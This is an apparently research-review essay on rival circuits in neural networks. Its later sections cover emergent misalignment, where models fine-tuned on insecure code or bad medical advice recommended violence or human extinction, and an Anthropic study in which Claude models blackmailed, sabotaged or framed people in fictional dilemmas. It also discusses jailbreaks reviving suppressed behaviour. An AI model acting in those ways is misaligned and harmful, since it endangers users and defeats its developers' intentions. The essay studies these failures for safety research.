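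The replacement relied on small changes to existing neurons. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The network had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. On this one example, the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern of responses barely changed. When the researchers reset the trained network's neurons to their activity from before memorization, the network largely stopped giving the memorized wrong answers but could still add.

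This is better evidence of suppression than probes alone, such as Ketha and Ramaswamy's. Du and colleagues' network still added new numbers correctly, so it clearly had a complete circuit for the rule.

Memorization also reused parts of the rule's circuit. In a second task, a network answered two-step questions, such as who is the crush of Adam's mentor. When Du and colleagues erased the intermediate answer, the mentor's identity, from the network's internal activity, the network became worse at reasoning correctly and, to a lesser degree, at recalling memorized false answers. Removing the rule would therefore have damaged the memories that overrode it. Because only 5% of the answers were false, it was probably easier for training to add corrections to a working rule than to build something separate.

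### Two grammar rules in one network

In arithmetic with false answers, each circuit helps fit the training data. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) studies a case closer to the theorem, in which two rules agree on every training example.

Their transformers learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb, which depends only on word order, or the main verb's auxiliary, which depends on the sentence's hierarchical structure. The two rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The word-order rule moves "doesn't" to the front, while the hierarchical rule correctly moves "does".

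The training set had 50,000 questions, all of which fitted both rules. In another 50,000 examples, the network only had to copy a statement. Some of these statements were like the one about the singing walrus, so the network was trained to copy such sentences but never to turn them into questions. The network had six layers with eight attention heads each and started from random weights.

Ahuja and colleagues looked for the rules by pruning attention heads. They attached a gate to each of the 48 heads and trained only the gates, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. A penalty pushed the gates to close, and a closed gate set its head's output to zero. They trained the gates in three ways:

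- On the original training data, to obtain a smaller version of the whole network.
- On 100 test questions that only the hierarchical rule gets right.
- On the training data, while making performance on those 100 questions as bad as possible.

After 15,000 training steps, the full network chose the right first word on 30% of the questions that separate the rules. The first method removed about 80% of the heads and left accuracy at 23%. The second found a subnetwork that scored 100% on these questions. The third found one that scored 0% on them but 100% on ordinary questions, which are the scores the word-order rule would produce.

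They repeated this every 1,000 steps. The word-order subnetwork first appeared at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. During the first third of training, the search sometimes failed to find the word-order subnetwork. After that, it found both subnetworks until training ended at 300,000 steps, even though the full network increasingly followed the hierarchical rule. By then the full network's average accuracy was about 75%, and some random starts reached 100%.

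#### Breaking the tie

If both rules survive because the data do not distinguish between them, adding a few examples that distinguish them should remove one. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 questions that only the hierarchical rule gets right to the original 100,000 examples. The full network then generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps, and they found no word-order subnetwork at any point in training. They also found none when they tried 128 combinations of pruning settings. When they instead added examples that only the word-order rule gets right, they could not find a fully hierarchical subnetwork.

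This experiment suggests that the network kept both rules because the data was ambiguous, not because transformers generally tend to keep both. Adding the extra examples may also be a practical way to prevent the word-order rule from forming, since they only had to make up about 9% of the data. But they were there from the start of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could remove the rule from a network that had already learned it.

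Ahuja and colleagues found the same coexistence in two verb-form tasks, and in the question task when the network had 4 or 16 heads per layer. With one head per layer, the searches for both subnetworks usually failed, yet the full network generalized better on average than the four-head network (about 70% versus 60%). They do not explain this result. Perhaps a single head per layer has to serve both rules, in which case switching off whole heads could not separate them.

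### Can pruning create what it finds?

The pruning method may build these subnetworks instead of discovering them. With 48 gates there are about 280 trillion possible subnetworks, and the method searches for one that gives the desired answers. It might combine heads that never worked together in the full network.

Ahuja and colleagues pruned networks with random weights to test whether pruning could create the rules itself. All three methods failed, so the gates cannot produce either rule by themselves. This control is limited, though, because a trained network contains many useful parts that a random one lacks. For example, a head that finds the main verb may have developed to help copy sentences, and pruning could put it to a new use.

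The networks trained on the additional questions are a better control. They were fully trained and could form questions, but the same search could not extract the word-order rule from them, so the search does not succeed on every trained network that can form questions.

The word-order subnetwork may still be the hierarchical solution with some crucial heads missing, rather than a separate circuit. BERT's answers similarly became cruder when Bhaskar and colleagues removed heads that both kinds of solution used. The third pruning method makes this more likely, because it looks for heads whose removal causes errors. A score of 0% also shows only that the subnetwork always chose a wrong first word, which need not be the first auxiliary. For one of the verb tasks, Ahuja and colleagues trained the gates on answers that followed the word-order rule, and the results were consistent. This addresses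 the concern about wrong words but not the one about missing heads.

#### A subnetwork that mixes two solutions

A later study supports the finding that subnetworks can generalize much better than the network that contains them, but shows why these subnetworks are hard to interpret. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese or logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. In one test they described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", and in another, subjects.

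| Task | New position of the phrase | Full network | Best subnetwork found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

Weight decay had not reduced these networks to a single solution after 500 epochs of training. But Kumon and Yanaka trained the pruning mask on thousands of examples of the new sentence type, whereas Ahuja and colleagues used 100. The extra examples gave mask training more opportunity to assemble a solution. The rise from 0.0% to 57.0% is particularly hard to interpret because the result varied widely between the three runs and the full network showed no sign of the ability.

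Kumon and Yanaka also tested whether the subnetworks relied on grammatical structure by erasing information about it from their internal activity. In most of the tests on indirect objects, accuracy fell almost to zero. In translation, however, the subnetwork still got some sentences right without information about which words depend on which. They conclude that it combined grammatical structure with a cruder method that the network had learned early in training. A subnetwork selected because it generalizes well may therefore contain more than the general solution.

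#### What a missing neuron proves

Pruning can also mislead in the other direction, by making neurons look dispensable. Doshi and colleagues found that the low-scoring neurons in their addition networks, besides memorizing, helped cancel small errors in the rule's output when there was little or no weight decay. Removing them left accuracy on unseen sums high, but the test loss rose and fell unevenly as memorized noise and useful corrections disappeared together. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that these neurons only memorized.

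Neurons that shrink during training are also ambiguous evidence. Merrill and colleagues saw neurons die out as their networks generalized, and Sager and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on addition. When the network first fitted its training data, the neurons in its first hidden layer had outgoing weights of nearly equal size. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the effective number of neurons had fallen to between 59% and 67% of the layer. By the end of training, about 84 of the 256 neurons had almost no influence on the next layer.

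Those 84 neurons fell out of use under ordinary training because the weight decay passed through the Adam optimizer, which enlarges it for weights with small gradients. A neuron with a weak gradient then shrinks whatever it computes, so its loss does not show that it held memorized answers. When Sager and colleagues gave the neurons gradients of equal size, almost all of them stayed in use, and the network still learned the rule.

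A network can therefore generalize without neurons dying, and dying neurons don't prove that it has lost its memorized answers. The size of the circuit left after pruning is an equally poor guide to what the network has lost, since Sager and colleagues found that it varied several-fold with the training setup for the same algorithm. Evidence that a particular behaviour cannot be restored is more convincing. When Doshi and colleagues removed the periodic neurons from a fully inverted network, the false answers hardly came back.

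## Do surviving rivals change behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

A rival circuit can survive training without affecting what the network does. The two grammar rules that Ahuja and colleagues found in one transformer gave the same answer to every training question, so keeping both could matter only for other sentences. Saying that a rival affects behaviour on a given input involves three separate claims: that the rival exists, that it is active on that input, and that its activity changes the answer.

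Suppose the circuits' contributions to the logits add, so that the margin of the right answer over the wrong one is a + b, where a comes from the winning circuit and b from the rival. The rival exists if some part of the network computes b. It is active on an input if b is clearly nonzero there. It changes the answer only if a and a + b have opposite signs. If a = 3, a rival with b = −2 is active but the network still answers correctly, while b = −4 makes the margin −1 and the answer wrong.

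To show that a rival circuit exists, researchers have to isolate it, for instance by pruning, and check that the same search finds nothing in a network that should lack it. To show that it is active on unfamiliar inputs, they have to measure what it adds to the logits on those inputs. To show that it changes the answer, they have to switch it off or amplify it on those inputs and compare the effect with the same intervention on randomly chosen parts of the network. Activity alone doesn't show that a circuit changes the answer, because Du and colleagues' addition network computed much of the correct answer before overriding it.

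### Equal test scores, different generalization

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifier on top. On ordinary examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

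The copies differed far more on sentences designed to make the shared-words rule fail. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. On sentences like "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", which does not imply "The artists saw the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%. No copy scored above 4% on passive sentences.

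McCoy and colleagues measured only the copies' answers, so their experiment doesn't establish any of the three claims about rivals. They suggest that the loss has many equally attractive minima and that small random differences determine which one a copy reaches. The copies may instead have been at different points on the way to the same solution. Each copy trained for only three passes through the data, and the BERT model that Bhaskar and colleagues studied learned to handle trick sentences late in training.

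Later work on the same 100 copies makes it less likely that they all share a single solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that copies that handle trick sentences relatively well and copies that fail on them lie in separate basins of the loss, so moving between the two groups would mean passing through weights with a higher loss. This difference is between networks, however, so each copy could still contain just one circuit.

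#### Which data make the outcome unstable

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found signs of rivalry within single training runs. The researchers used the same question task as Ahuja and colleagues, with 50 random starts for each version of the training data. The questions always fitted both the word-order rule and the hierarchical rule. Between versions, the researchers changed only the statements the network had to copy.

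The networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when every statement they copied had a clause inside its subject, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". When none of the copied statements had such a clause, all 50 networks failed to learn the rule. Statements that the networks only had to copy therefore helped determine how they formed questions.

All the networks answered ordinary questions perfectly. On questions that separate the two rules, accuracy settled in some runs and kept swinging between high and low in others. Qin and colleagues measured the swings as the average size of the change in accuracy between checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps. Every stable run ended at 100% or 0% on these questions, meaning that the network applied one rule to all of them. When one kind of statement dominated the data, most runs were stable and followed the matching rule. More even mixtures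 produced more unstable runs. In some mixtures, such as one with 10% simpler statements, the stable runs split between the two rules.

The variety of the copied statements mattered as well. In one set of experiments, all of them had a clause inside the subject, but the number of distinct sentence structures varied:

| Distinct structures | Training | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | The hierarchical rule, but only for structures it had seen |
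| 5 to 20 | Unstable | No consistent rule |
| 50 or more | Stable | The hierarchical rule for new structures too |

Two active circuits of nearly equal strength could produce such swings, because a small change in either would flip the sign of their total on many questions at once. Qin and colleagues also attribute the swings to competing rules, but they measured only accuracy, so the evidence that both rules exist inside one network still comes mainly from Ahuja and colleagues' pruning. The networks trained on fewer than five structures seem to fail differently, with a rule that works on familiar structures but not on others.

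### Features that a network learned but underused

Image classifiers provide clearer evidence that a network can contain a useful circuit that other circuits outweigh. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appeared on a matching background, such as a waterbird on water. The researchers scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

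One network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. In a network that had never seen a mismatched background during training, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The weights had not changed, so both networks must already have been able to get the answer from the bird alone.

Replacing the backgrounds with grey also corrected many of the answers, so the route from the background was active and had changed them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a whole image were close to the sum of the logits for the background alone and the bird alone, which fits the additive picture well. However, the intervention changes the image rather than the network, so it does not show where the two routes run or how much they share.

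To change the balance, Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the network's last layer and trained a new one, leaving everything else as it was. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so retraining it changes how much each feature counts but not the features themselves. They trained the new layer on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Three of their benchmarks gave these results:

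| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond or not | Sex of the person | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |

Average accuracy on the bird images fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. A drop is understandable because the average gives most weight to the common combinations of bird and background, where the background helps.

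The bird networks began with weights pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which may have supplied the bird features, so the researchers also trained smaller networks from scratch. Each image had a 0 or a 1 in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half, either another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks got every image wrong in at least one of the groups whose halves disagreed. A new last layer could still classify the digits and clothing accurately, but not the cars and trucks. When the halves disagreed in 1% or 5% of the training images, the new layer could classify all three kinds of picture well.

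The result for photographs fits gradient starvation, and in that case there may be no useful rival to bring back.

Retraining the last layer can also create a route to the answer that the original network lacked, a weakness it shares with Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes. The grey-background test avoids this by using the original last layer, but blanking out part of an image can introduce a new cue. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that an empty top half resembles a 1 more than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels.

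Retraining only the last layer is also not always enough. On images whose shape and texture suggest different answers, a standard network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those same images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture therefore seems to come from the earlier layers.

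### Recalled facts against the prompt

Researchers can intervene on rival mechanisms in a language model while it is producing an answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model answers "Apple" if it recalls the fact and "Google" if it copies from the prompt. The smallest GPT-2 model copied in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

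The researchers converted each attention head's output into logits to see which answer it favoured. Several heads in the later layers promoted the copied word. Two others, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of the opposition to it. These two heads also attended mainly to "Google", but they lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that these two heads paid to "Google" by five, changing nothing else in the network. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. Switching off both heads instead lowered the share from 4.13% to 0.65%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, multiplying the attention of three heads in the same way raised it from 30% to 50%. These experiments support all three claims, because the researchers identified a mechanism that opposes copying, measured its contribution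 on the conflicting prompts, and changed the answers by strengthening it.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, but found it much less general than it first appeared. For nearly half of the original prompts, GPT-2 did not rank the correct fact first even without the contradiction. After they filtered the prompts, the intervention still raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. But over half of the original prompts were about cars and computers, and in most of those the answer was a company already named in the product's name, such as "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, copying still won after the intervention.

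The prompt's wording affected GPT-2's answers about as much as the two heads did. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the fact 49.8% of the time with no intervention. Adding the intervention almost eliminated copying, but GPT-2 then gave neither the fact nor the copied answer on more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts. Weakening one mechanism therefore does not guarantee that the other will take over.

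In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found only one head that strongly favoured copying. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The computation may be spread more widely in this model, or reading logits from intermediate layers may miss the important heads.

#### Heads that change sides

A head's role can also depend on the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested a model with about 2 billion parameters on the names of capital cities. They put a single false sentence in the prompt and ranked the heads by how much switching each one off raised the probability of the false answer. They then replaced the sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the same falsehood. Switching off two of the top four heads now lowered the probability of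 the false answer instead, by 0.17 and 0.13.

The effects of separate interventions were not additive either. With the supporting paragraph, the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful component raised this to 0.12, and on the top three to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing an early component alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

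They had more success with a method that allows for these changes. They selected only heads whose effect had the same direction in every kind of conflict and saved those heads' outputs from a normal run. They then ran the model again, adding in scaled copies of those outputs. This almost completely reversed the preference for the prompt's answer, even with supporting paragraphs. The stored fact had therefore survived in a usable form, although no fixed set of heads recalled it in every context.

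Two stored facts can also conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) located such conflicts in the last few layers of four language models, in a subset of attention heads that differed between models. It tentatively concludes that no universal circuit resolves these conflicts, and that the answer comes from whichever stored fact the prompt activates most strongly. If so, a rival could be harmless on most prompts but dominate on a few, and an average over many prompts would hide this.

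### Old abilities beneath a thin change

Fine-tuning can leave a rival behind when it changes how a model uses an ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues examined this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using networks whose abilities they knew in advance. Some were transformers whose weights they generated directly from a short program with a tool called Tracr. Others were trained on tasks such as counting letters in strings generated by artificial grammars.

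Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changed the original ability and usually added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper. If the original computation produces f(x), the fine-tuned network produces g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper. The wrapper often occupied only a few weights or neurons in the later layers. When the researchers pruned these, the network could use its old ability again but could no longer do the new task.

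They also found that a linear probe could still recover the answers the original network would have given. A few more training steps on some of the original data revived an ability that seemed to have disappeared. They saw similar effects in language models trained on simple stories.

Pruning is the strongest of these three tests because deleting a few weights is unlikely to teach a network a task it never learned. Quick retraining is weaker evidence, since it could rebuild a damaged ability from the pieces that remain. Du and colleagues ran a test much like pruning in 2025, when they reset neurons to their earlier activity.

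How often fine-tuning works this way in large models is less certain. Jain and colleagues mainly studied small networks with clearly separated tasks. They also fine-tuned with a low learning rate, often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, and larger updates might overwrite more.

An intact ability affects behaviour only when nothing suppresses it. Jain and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning can accidentally remove the suppression. For example, a developer who trains a model for an unrelated task may remove the wrapper that kept it from giving harmful answers. An unusual prompt might have the same effect without changing the weights. They regard jailbreaks, prompts that make a model do what fine-tuning was supposed to prevent, as arguable support for this. A successful jailbreak shows that the model can still produce the behaviour, but showing that the original circuit produces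 it would require the same kind of intervention as in the small networks.

### One circuit that extrapolates badly

A network can also fail on unfamiliar inputs without having rival circuits. A single circuit may fit all the training data but give wrong answers elsewhere because the data didn't determine what it should do there.

Jain and colleagues' counting task shows how this can happen. Suppose a network built to count the letter a is fine-tuned to count the letter b, and every training string contains exactly two more b's than a's. The network can get every training answer right by counting the a's and adding 2. Given a string with five of each letter, it would then answer 7 instead of 5. This method doesn't require a circuit that counts b's, so switching off the wrapper (the step that adds 2) would restore the old task but might not leave the network able to count b's.

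The two explanations predict different results when researchers intervene:

| Test | A rival outweighs a good circuit | One circuit extrapolates badly |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspected rival | Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs rises without retraining | Accuracy stays low or falls |
| Remove the misleading cue from the input | The network gives the right answer | The network has little left to go on |
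| Measure the logits of both answers | Different parts of the network support each answer | No part clearly supports the right answer |
| Remove the good circuit instead | Unfamiliar inputs get worse, while familiar ones may stay accurate | There is no separate good circuit to remove |

The bird classifiers fit the first explanation. Removing the background immediately improved their answers, and the bird and the background contributed almost additively to the logits.

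BERT is harder to classify, because its crude and better solutions share the word-matching heads. Bhaskar and colleagues found that no subnetwork with more than 30% of its components removed handled trick sentences as well as the full model. This suggests that BERT doesn't contain a small, better circuit that is outweighed by a crude one, but the evidence is weak because they searched only for subnetworks that preserved the model's predictions on ordinary examples. A search for subnetworks that do better on trick sentences might have found such a circuit.

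The subnetworks also failed in different ways. One scored 41.4% on sentences with subject and object swapped but 18.0% on sentences with a clause after "if". Another scored 19.5% on the first kind and 50.2% on the second. BERT therefore seems to have several partly separate additions for different kinds of sentence, rather than one complete grammatical circuit that a cruder rival suppresses.

Extra training data cannot easily settle the question. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) proposed that BERT ignores word order mainly because the fine-tuning data contain too few examples where word order matters, rather than because of a limitation in the pretrained model. They generated such examples by transforming existing sentences. But if a model improves after training on them, the training may have strengthened an existing circuit or built a new one.

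Searching for a better subnetwork has a similar problem if the search uses the same kind of unfamiliar input as the final test, because the search itself may assemble the solution. In Kumon and Yanaka's translation task, for example, the training sentences never had a phrase such as "in the room" near the beginning, so the full network may have had no circuit that worked in that position. A stricter test would select the subnetwork using one kind of unfamiliar sentence and score it on another. If accuracy also rose on the second kind, it would be much harder to argue that the search had assembled the solution.

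## Which solution wins when a language model is fine-tuned?

A small set of fine-tuning examples usually doesn't determine how broadly the new behaviour should apply, and a language model can learn a much broader solution than its trainers expected. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it encouraged people to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violence for getting money fast and argued that humanity should be wiped out. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with human values or its developers' intentions.

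Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has the same effect. If every training example is a medical question with a harmful answer, the solutions "give bad medical advice" and "behave badly in general" both fit the data. They differ only on non-medical questions, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general one. Experts failed to predict these results in a survey registered before they were known.

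In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why the general solution wins. A "solution" here is a trained change to the weights, together with the behaviour it produces. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions many times and had another language model judge the answers. They did not trace either solution as a circuit from input to logits.

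The researchers easily located the general solution by subtracting the network's average internal activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to a normal model's activity made it misaligned, and removing that direction from a misaligned model restored its normal behaviour. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, insecure code and dangerous sports advice had very similar vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

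### Forcing the narrow solution

Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't keep the change narrow. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with fewer bad examples it learned neither the narrow solution nor the general one well.

Soligo and colleagues therefore penalized changes outside medicine directly. They generated good and bad advice in other domains, such as finance, and compared the fine-tuned model's predictions on this text with the original model's. The difference between the two sets of predictions is the KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every next token the same probability. The combined loss was

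cross-entropy on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other advice,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model learned to give bad advice only on medical questions:

| Training data and method | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice | below 5% | 0% |
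| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

With a weaker penalty, a model could give no misaligned answers to the general questions but show general misalignment when the researchers scaled up its fine-tuned weights. The model had learned the general solution, but the penalty had kept it too weak to affect the answers, much as fine-tuning can suppress old abilities without removing them. For their comparisons, the researchers used only models that stayed narrow under this scaling.

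Narrow solutions also appeared without a penalty when the model trained repeatedly on very few examples. The number was about four for the smallest trainable change to a layer's weights, and between 15 and 25 for a larger one. This resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, because storing a handful of answers may be easier than changing the model's general behaviour. The resemblance is loose, though, since these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

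### Lower loss, smaller weights

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three kinds of fine-tuning, each applied to layer 24 of 48. The simplest adds one trained vector to the residual stream. The other two use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one with rank 1 and the other with rank 32. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W₀ + AB. The rank limits how complicated the change can be.

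They measured efficiency by multiplying the trained parameters by a range of factors and recording the loss on the bad medical advice at each resulting norm. The general solution's lowest loss was below the narrow solution's and usually occurred at a smaller norm. Unlike the winning circuit in the efficiency theory of grokking, the general solution fits the training data better, so gradient descent would favour it even without weight decay.

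Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the narrow models trained on two objectives at once, and adding a second objective tends to worsen performance on the first. These narrow solutions do perform worse, but a better way of finding narrow solutions might reduce the gap.

The stability test added noise to the trained parameters x according to

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random and perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the result has the same norm and only its direction changes. At ε = 0.6, for example, the parameters become 0.8x + 0.6y. For every amount of noise and all three kinds of fine-tuning, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

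The most informative experiment removed the KL penalty from a model that had already learned the narrow solution. Further training on the same medical examples turned it back into a generally misaligned model, with both the single vector and LoRA. Some change was expected because the penalty had been keeping the loss higher, but the model could have lowered its loss by getting better at bad medical advice alone. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow, though this result is less informative because the penalty acts directly against the general solution.

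Soligo and colleagues also found that, at a given norm, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. They suspect that models already have an influential representation of misalignment from pretraining. In a 2025 presentation of this work, they listed its main weaknesses: the measures lack a strong theoretical basis, nobody had tested whether they predict how a new model will generalize, and the hypotheses about pretraining had not been tested with pretraining experiments.

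### The cost of "only if medical"

These tests show that the general solution has a lower loss but not why. Members of the team hypothesize that the narrow solution has a higher loss because it has to recognize when a question is medical, and cross-entropy penalizes even rare mistakes heavily.

Suppose a narrow model, which gives bad answers only to medical questions, assigns the bad answer a probability of 1 on 99 medical questions but misclassifies the hundredth as non-medical and assigns the bad answer there a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is −log(0.001)/100, or about 0.069. A general model that assigns the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on all 100 questions has a lower loss, about 0.051, although it does worse on 99 of them. Ambiguous questions also raise the narrow model's loss. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, so the narrow model has to split its probability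 between good and bad answers, while the general model doesn't.

Researchers can test the hypothesis by checking whether a narrow model is less confident in its bad answers when a question is less clearly medical. But language models are good at recognizing medical questions, and a narrow model could treat every doubtful case as medical. This might lead it to give bad dental advice, but not to praise dictators. The disadvantage of needing a condition therefore explains some spillover more easily than it explains misalignment across unrelated subjects. Such broad misalignment requires the model to already represent bad medical advice and other bad behaviour together, probably because they occur together in its pretraining text.

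Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, attributed the misalignment to LoRA. If the rank is too low for the model to learn a new skill, the easiest way to produce insecure code may be to amplify a malicious personality the model can already imitate. Misalignment should then be rare at very low ranks, where the model learns little, and at very high ranks, where it can learn to write insecure code directly. Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter model at 18 ranks between 2 and 512, and misalignment did peak at around rank 50.

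This is weak support, because only about 2% of the answers were misaligned and most of the effect came from two questions. Above rank 192, Cundy also had to store the model's weights at lower precision, which may have affected the decline. LoRA's limits cannot be the whole cause, because Soligo and colleagues also produced misaligned models when they trained all the weights. A very low rank does not prevent the effect either, since other researchers have produced it with rank 1.

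### What later studies found

Three studies from 2026 affect how much we should trust this account. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase made the model misaligned. Just 40 safe examples seemed to undo this, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe training had protected it.

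The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned a second time. Earlier work had also linked an abrupt turn in the LoRA weights to the start of misalignment, but Rao and colleagues could not reproduce this link. Their weights turned sharply at about step 200, but misalignment did not rise then.

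Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier papers suggested. Their evidence is strongest against claims of quick or lasting recovery. They do not refute Soligo and colleagues' main result, because they reproduced the original effect and did not compare a narrow solution with a general one. Still, the length of the training answers strongly affects the model, so it is clearly learning more from them than whether the advice is good.

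Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for other solutions by varying the learning rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs where one had both a lower training loss and better general behaviour than the other. The largest such advantage shrank steadily as they used more test questions, as it would if it came from sampling noise. In most cases, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

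This fits with the narrow solution being hard to reach, but it doesn't show that no other solutions exist. Learning-rate schedules change the steps training takes across the loss surface, whereas Soligo and colleagues had to change the loss itself. Zhang and colleagues accept that their runs may have ended in different minima that all produce misalignment.

The same study raises doubts about whether fine-tuning simply selects one of two solutions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones caused some too. Training on good answers does not reward a model for learning to "behave badly in general", so fine-tuning may instead have undone some of the model's earlier safety training. The model would then have lost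 old behaviour without adopting a new solution.

Domingues and colleagues found much less of this. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a control with the same questions and aligned answers. The controls caused almost no misalignment. The source of the answers may explain the difference, since answers written by chemists for an internet forum probably sound less like an AI assistant than the control answers do. Neither study tested this explanation.

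Domingues and colleagues also replaced the usual single score with separate measures of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly on these measures, so the general solution is probably not one uniform "evil" setting. Different datasets may push a model in a shared direction, as Soligo and colleagues' vectors suggest, while also changing it in ways specific to each dataset. How harmless a fine-tuned model's answers are also depends on the question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers would be afterwards.

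### Alignment training that stays narrow

A few thousand good answers often fail to change a model's general behaviour, even though a few thousand bad ones can. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases.

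The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, then tried other kinds of data:

| Training data | Size | Misaligned actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
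| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, showed the same pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

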